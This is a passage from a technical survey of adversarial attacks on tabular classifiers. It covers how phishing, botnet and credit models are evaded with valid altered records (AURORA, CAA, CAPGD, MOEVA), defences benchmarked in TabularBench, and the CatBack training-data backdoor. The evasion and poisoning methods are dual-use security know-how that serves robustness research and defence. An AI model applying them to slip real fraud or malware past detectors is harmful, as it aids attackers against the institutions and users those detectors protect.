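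Ruling out changes entirely had a different effect. Using a detector with only eight features, Allagan and colleagues assumed that phishers could not give a site's traffic, age or reputation a fully legitimate value. Between 17 and 19 per cent of phishing sites then could not evade the tree-based detectors, while the median for the rest stayed at two. Defenders may therefore benefit more from knowing which changes are impossible than from knowing the exact cost of each possible one.

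Allagan and colleagues conclude that the cheapest change limits how robust any classifier can be. They assume in their proof that a single cheap change already gets a good share of the sites past the classifier, but that share depends on how the classifier was trained, and all four of theirs had ordinary training. On IEEE-CIS, the random forest with merged embeddings kept its full accuracy against an attacker with $10, even though new devices and addresses were as cheap as before.

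## Mixed tables: keeping altered records valid

Most real tables mix categories with amounts, counts and dates, and the columns depend on one another. A loan's monthly instalment follows from its size, interest rate and term, so an attacker who changes the term must also change the instalment, or the lender's software may reject the record before the classifier scores it. A valid attack therefore has to keep each one-hot group intact and satisfy the rules that connect columns. The attacks in the earlier sections work on purely categorical data and mostly don't enforce those rules.

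### Broken one-hot groups

An attack built for images treats every column as a pixel. Suppose three columns record whether a network connection is open, closed or reset, and their original values are $(1,0,0)$. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways the altered values can be invalid.

| After the attack | Fault |
|---|---|
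| (0.6, 0.4, 0) | values other than 0 and 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | two states at once |
| (0, 0, 0) | no state |

(The last one can be legitimate if the table has no column for one of the states. An attack can't tell the difference, so Silva and colleagues count it as invalid.)

They built a testing tool, AURORA, and tried it on a CatBoost intrusion detector with four features: the bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the connection state. The detector was right on 99.3 per cent of 1,000 test records. HopSkipJump, an image attack that needs only the detector's outputs, then put values of up to 247,739 into the connection-state columns. In valid records the averages of these columns add up to 1, but after the attack each average was above 700. The attack probably used one range for all columns, and byte counts can easily reach 247,739.

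Such numbers can fool a detector made of decision trees because the training columns held only zeros and ones. Any split on those columns lies between 0 and 1, so 247,739 has the same effect as 1. A record with large numbers in every state column is therefore classified as if the connection were in all states at once, which never occurred in training.

### Repair after the attack

AURORA can repair these records. It sets the largest entry in each one-hot group to 1 and the rest to 0, and it rounds numbers that should be whole. The table gives the percentage of records whose label changed, and the percentage of malicious records labelled benign when that was the aim. A2PM switches whole category values, so it needs no repair.

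| Attack | Label changed, raw | Label changed, repaired | Malicious to benign, raw | Malicious to benign, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 68.8 | 9.4 | 100 | 12.2 |
| HopSkipJump | 81.8 | 42.9 | 100 | 48.3 |
| A2PM | – | 89.2 | – | 84.5 |

Repairing records after the attack clearly doesn't find the strongest valid attack. A2PM's results show that at least 89 per cent of the records had a successful valid change, and HopSkipJump with repair found fewer than half of these. A2PM took 0.17 seconds, while HopSkipJump took more than three minutes. A typical successful A2PM attack switched one category and barely changed the numerical values, whereas a typical successful HopSkipJump attack switched both categories.

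One cause is that the largest entry is a poor guide to which category would help the attack. Once an entry is past a tree's split, making it larger has no effect, so the choice between 247,739 and 200,000 is nearly arbitrary. A smooth classifier has a similar problem. Suppose it raises an alarm whenever the score $2b_1+b_2-b_3$ is positive. An image attack might move $(1,0,0)$ to $(-0.6,\,0.5,\,0.4)$, which scores −1.1. Keeping the largest entry gives $(0,1,0)$, which scores 1 and still sets off the alarm, whereas the third category would have scored −1 and avoided it.

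More careful repair can fail too. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) ran an ordinary gradient attack on a botnet detector, then used a mathematical solver to look for the nearest record that obeyed all the rules. The altered records all fooled the detector but broke at least one rule each, and once the solver had made them valid, none fooled it. An evolutionary search found a valid attack for every record, so such attacks did exist.

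### AURORA's penalty on invalid records

AURORA also offers a penalty that reduces the weight of unrealistic records in the results. It measures each record's distance from the original, counting 2 for a switched category because two indicators change. It then compares the distance with a threshold,

$$T = 2C+\sum_j |\text{median of numerical feature } j| ,$$

where $C$ is the number of categorical features. Records within the threshold count in full, and beyond it their weight falls steadily. Each broken one-hot group adds to the distance, but only if the record is already past the threshold. For raw HopSkipJump, the typical distance was 147 and the threshold 4.03. That gives a weight of about 0.14 per cent, and the rate of changed labels falls from 81.8 to 0.12 per cent.

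The penalty works on such extreme records but would miss subtler faults. The fractional group $(0.6,\,0.4,\,0)$ differs from the original in two positions, so its distance is 2 and it receives full weight. The term $2C$ also allows an attacker to switch every category in the record without reducing its weight.

AURORA's final score is 100 minus the average of three numbers: the adjusted rate of changed labels, the adjusted rate of success at reaching a chosen label, and the unadjusted relative loss of accuracy. In the worst case, the detector scored 73 ("robust") against the raw image attacks and 13 ("not robust") against the repaired attacks and A2PM. Most of that difference comes from A2PM, because the repaired image attacks alone would give about 55. Silva and colleagues present the 73 as a warning that an unsuitable test can make a weak model look safe. They suggest that future attacks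 enforce validity at every step, and they leave rules between columns to later work.

### Writing the rules down

Simonetto and colleagues (2024) already do both in Constrained Adaptive Attack, or CAA. They distinguish four kinds of rule:

- immutability: the attacker can't change this feature at all;
- boundaries: the feature has a lowest and a highest value;
- type: the feature is continuous, a whole number or a category;
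- relations: a formula connects several features.

In their credit data, which come from the American company Lending Club, 19 features are immutable because the lender controls them. A loan's term is 36 or 60 months, and its instalment $I$ follows from the amount $L$, the monthly rate $R$ and the term $T$:

$$I=L\,\frac{R(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T-1}.$$

For a loan of $10,000 at 1 per cent a month, the monthly instalment is $332.14 over 36 months and $222.44 over 60. Switching the term without changing the instalment therefore gives a record that no real loan could have. Cost matrices can't enforce the rule that the instalment must match the term, because they only set a penalty for each switch within a single feature.

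The attack turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys it. For the rules that the term is 36 or 60 and that a borrower's open accounts don't exceed the total, the penalty is

$$\min(|T-36|,\,|T-60|)+\max(0,\ \text{open}-\text{total}).$$

A term of 40 months with 12 open accounts out of a total of 10 gives a penalty of $4+2=6$. Gradient steps have trouble with categories such as the term. As the term increases from 36 months, the penalty rises until 48 and only then falls, so small steps tend to end up back at 36.

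### CAPGD: repairing at every step

The gradient part of CAA is CAPGD. It maximises the classifier's loss minus the penalties, and runs as follows:

1. Start once from the original record and once from a random point nearby.
2. Take a step along the gradient and return to the permitted distance from the original.
3. Blend this step with the previous one, so that the search keeps some of its momentum.
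4. Repair the record. If a rule has the form "this feature equals that formula", compute the formula and fill in the result. Restore immutable features, boundaries and types.
5. At set checkpoints, halve the step size if the loss has stopped improving or has risen in fewer than three quarters of the recent steps.
6. Stop after 10 steps and return the record with the highest value found.

The repair happens inside the loop, so the next gradient is computed on the repaired record. The penalty handles inequalities between features, such as the one for open accounts, because the repair doesn't enforce them.

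Simonetto and colleagues measured the effect of repairing records at every step. On the credit data, it lowered the accuracy of one network under attack from 30.4 to 6.3 per cent and that of another from 38.3 to 27.1. On the other three data sets it made almost no difference. This supports the suggestion by Silva and colleagues, at least for tables with formulas like the one for the instalment. The adaptive step size helped more widely. Across all the tests, CAPGD succeeded on every record where either of two older gradient attacks did, and on 6,597 records that both had missed.

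### MOEVA: evolving a population of records

The evolutionary part, MOEVA, comes from the 2021 paper. It needs the classifier's predicted probability but no gradient:

1. Make many copies of the original record, which is valid by definition.
2. Combine pairs of records by taking a stretch of columns from one and the rest from the other.
3. Change some features of the offspring at random. Leave immutable features alone and obey every rule that concerns a single feature.
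4. Score each record on three things: the probability of the correct label, the distance from the original and the total penalty. Lower is better for all three.
5. Keep the records that no other record beats overall, fill the remaining places with a varied selection, and return to step 2.

A random change can take a loan's term straight from 36 to 60 months, without passing through the worse-scoring values in between. The instalment is then wrong, but the record can still be kept because of its other scores until a later change corrects it. Step 2 is safe for categories only if the program treats each one-hot group as a unit. Cutting $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ between the first and second columns and swapping the remainders would produce the invalid codes $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,0,0)$.

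CAA first runs CAPGD, which is fast, and then runs MOEVA, which handles complicated rules better, on only the records where CAPGD failed. In one comparison, only CAPGD succeeded on 477 records and only MOEVA succeeded on 953, so using both also alters more records successfully than using either alone.

### Results by data set and network

The tests cover phishing addresses (URL), Lending Club loans (LCLD), botnet traffic (CTU) and survival in intensive care (WiDS). TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, RLN and STG learn which inputs to rely on less, and VIME first learns to fill in hidden values. The table gives percentage accuracy on the class an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing sites or loans that weren't repaid. Invalid records count as failed attacks. The last two columns give running times in seconds. CAPGD by itself took 1 to 9 seconds.

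| Data | Network | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | MOEVA time | CAA time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | TabTransformer | 93.6 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 | 75 | 17 |
| | RLN | 94.4 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 10.8 | 74 | 19 |
| | VIME | 92.5 | 56.3 | 56.5 | 49.5 | 70 | 51 |
| | STG | 93.3 | 72.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 | 90 | 73 |
| | TabNet | 93.4 | 19.3 | 17.5 | 11.0 | 165 | 58 |
| LCLD | TabTransformer | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 124 | 83 |
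| | RLN | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 50 | 10 |
| | VIME | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 | 49 | 13 |
| | STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 60 | 57 |
| | TabNet | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 68 | 23 |
| CTU | TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 98 | 110 |
| | RLN | 97.8 | 97.8 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 98 | 112 |
| | VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 107 | 116 |
| | STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 105 | 119 |
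| | TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 157 | 182 |
| WiDS | TabTransformer | 75.5 | 48.0 | 59.2 | 45.9 | 65 | 49 |
| | RLN | 77.5 | 61.8 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 52 | 49 |
| | VIME | 72.3 | 51.4 | 59.4 | 50.3 | 48 | 41 |
| | STG | 77.6 | 65.1 | 68.8 | 63.8 | 64 | 59 |
| | TabNet | 79.7 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 | 77 | 25 |

Accuracy without an attack is a poor guide to accuracy under one. On the loan data, RLN is two points more accurate than STG without an attack, but under attack its accuracy falls to zero while STG's is 53.6 per cent. CAA is at least as effective as both of its parts, CAPGD and MOEVA, in every case, and is up to five times as fast as MOEVA. On the botnet data, where CAPGD never succeeds, including it adds 8 to 16 per cent to the running time. A graph search from the same line of work as Universal Greedy beat CAA only once, by 0.6 points, and took up to 418 times as long.

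The features in the botnet data must satisfy 360 rules. Two of these rules each link 90 features, because separate counts of the same packets have to match. Simonetto and colleagues removed rules to see which ones stopped CAPGD. When they kept only the rule that a packet holds at most 1,500 bytes, TabNet's accuracy under CAPGD fell from 96.1 to 31.4 per cent. Accuracy was 43.0 per cent with a random tenth of the 324 inequalities and 84.5 per cent with half of them. CAPGD fails more often as the number of these inequalities grows, because the gradients of their penalties point in different directions.

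MOEVA isn't exhaustive either. RLN's accuracy on the botnet data was 94.0 per cent after 100 generations of the attack, 24.1 per cent after 200 and zero after 1,000, so stopping at 100 would make it look safe. On the loan data, more generations sometimes made the attack slightly worse because MOEVA discarded successful records in favour of others. A population ten times as large prevented this but took 3.4 times as long. Saving every valid success as soon as it appears would solve the problem with less computation.

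MOEVA also works on tree-based models. It reduced XGBoost's accuracy from 68.3 to 9.1 per cent on the loan data and from 97.4 to 27.3 per cent on the phishing data. On the loan data, a random forest's accuracy was 22.3 per cent under direct attack but only 5.3 per cent on the most effective set of records made against a neural network, so the direct search had missed many attacks.

### Can the attack switch a category at all?

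These results may be weaker evidence about categories than they appear. CAA limits the straight-line distance between the original and the altered record to 0.5. If every column runs from 0 to 1, as in the 2021 paper's formulation, switching a one-hot category moves the record by $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, and flipping a yes-or-no feature moves it by 1. Unless the program measures categories in some other way, the standard setting rules out all such changes, and the table covers only attacks on the numerical columns.

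The malware data in *TabularBench*, a later benchmark by the same group, fit this reading. They have 24,222 features, many of which record whether a program imports a particular function. All five networks kept between 93 and 97 per cent accuracy under CAA without any defence. Yet the add-only attacks on malware detectors succeeded by switching on a handful of such features, whereas the distance limit here would forbid switching on even one.

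Simonetto and colleagues also tried a distance of 5, which allows up to 12 switches. Accuracy under attack then fell to 8.4 per cent or less for every network on the intensive-care data and to 2.3 per cent or less on the phishing data. That limit also allows much larger numerical changes, so the fall doesn't show how much the categories contributed. A separate budget for categories, counted in altered features or in money, would isolate their effect.

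### TabularBench: defences and false alarms

*TabularBench* tests more than 200 models with CAA, with and without adversarial training. On the phishing data, adversarial training seems to work very well. The false-alarm rates below, derived from the benchmark's precision and recall, show part of its downside. All numbers are percentages.

| Network | Accuracy under CAA, ordinary training | Accuracy under CAA, adversarial training | False alarms, ordinary training | False alarms, adversarial training |
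|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 8.9 | 56.7 | 6 | 8 |
| RLN | 10.8 | 56.2 | 6 | 9 |
| VIME | 49.5 | 69.8 | 7 | 8 |
| STG | 58.0 | 90.0 | 9 | 22 |
| TabNet | 11.0 | 91.8 | 5 | 59 |

The two networks that look most robust also flag the most harmless addresses. The benchmark attacks only phishing addresses, so a network that flagged everything would score 100 per cent. TabNet has moved well toward flagging everything, while TabTransformer and RLN gained more than 45 points with two or three extra false alarms per hundred harmless addresses.

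Some models collapsed completely. In the 2024 paper, VIME keeps 100.0 per cent accuracy under attack on the botnet data after adversarial training with synthetic records. The detailed results in *TabularBench* show that this model labels almost all traffic as botnet traffic and that its overall accuracy is 0.7 per cent. On the loan data, TabNet made the opposite error and flagged no loans. *TabularBench* excludes the collapsed models from its main comparisons, and readers of the earlier table should do the same.

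Adding synthetic records to the training data helped in most of the remaining cases, but no single method of generating them was always best. Cutmix, the simplest method, builds a new row by mixing half the features of two rows from the same class. It gave the best result in 7 of 20 combinations of data and network, even though mixing two loans can easily break the instalment formula. The benchmark also compared CAA with attacks that ignore the rules. For ordinarily trained models, robustness to one kind of attack didn't predict robustness to the other.

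Simonetto and colleagues (2021) proposed adding rules as a different defence. For a pair of important features, the defender creates a third that is 1 if exactly one of the pair is at or above its average. An altered record must keep this third feature consistent with the other two. This cut MOEVA's success rate from 97.5 to 80.4 per cent on the loans and from 100 per cent to zero on the botnet data, about as much as adversarial training did.

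The protection may be weaker than it appears from these numbers. In a real system the defender computes the extra feature from the other two, so it is consistent whatever the attacker does. The rule mainly hinders a search that has to guess the feature's value. An attacker could instead compute that value after each change, much as CAPGD's repair fills in the instalment.

### CatBack: turning categories back into numbers

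An attacker can also avoid one-hot groups by searching in their own encoding. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) uses this approach for a backdoor attack, which takes place during training. The attacker makes the same alteration, called the trigger, to a small share of the training records and gives them a label of their choice. The trained model behaves normally on other records but returns that label when a record contains the trigger.

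CatBack places the values of each categorical feature on a line according to how often they occur. If a value occurs $c$ times and the most common one $c_{\max}$ times, its position is

$$r=\frac{c_{\max}-c}{c_{\max}-1}.$$

With 601 debit cards, 301 credit cards and 101 prepaid cards, the positions are 0, 0.5 and 0.83. Categories with equal counts get slightly different positions. Every column is now a single number, so the attacker can train a model on these numbers and use its gradient to find one list of shifts, one per column, that pushes records towards the chosen label. The attacker then replaces each shifted position with the nearest real category.

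Suppose the shift for the card type is 0.4. A debit card moves to 0.4 and becomes a credit card, a credit card moves to 0.9 and becomes a prepaid card, and a prepaid card stays as it is. A fixed shift on one-hot columns, followed by keeping the largest entry, can't make both changes, because it either leaves a card unchanged or turns it into the one type with the largest shift. Two entries of that shift must also differ by more than 1 to change any card, whereas a shift of 0.17 is enough here to turn credit into prepaid.

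Neighbouring values on the line have only their rarity in common, so their order is as artificial as numbering the cards 1, 2 and 3. The attacker uses this order only for his search, and converts the poisoned records back to ordinary categories before anyone else trains on them. Every one-hot group is therefore valid, and the victim can use any encoding. In the main tests the victim used integer codes. When the attacker altered 2 per cent of the training records, the trigger worked on 93 to 99.6 per cent of inputs in the census data and 88 to 100 per cent in the bank-marketing data, for one of the two target labels. Accuracy on normal records hardly changed in most cases.

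It isn't clear how much of this success comes from the categories. An older backdoor that puts random values into numerical columns worked on 53 to 88 per cent of census records for the three neural networks, but it did slightly better than CatBack on XGBoost. The older backdoor also lacks CatBack's gradient search, so the comparison changes two things. Running CatBack on the numerical columns alone would separate their effects.

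The conversion guarantees a valid value in each column but doesn't check relations between columns or protect immutable features. In the census data, the trigger may alter race or family relationship, which a person can't readily change, and it could pair "husband" with "never married". General outlier detectors did not reliably detect the poisoned records. In the census data, Isolation Forest found none of the 520, and another detector found 94 but also flagged more than half of the clean records. Explicit rules like those in CAA could catch impossible pairings, though they would still miss a trigger that obeyed them.
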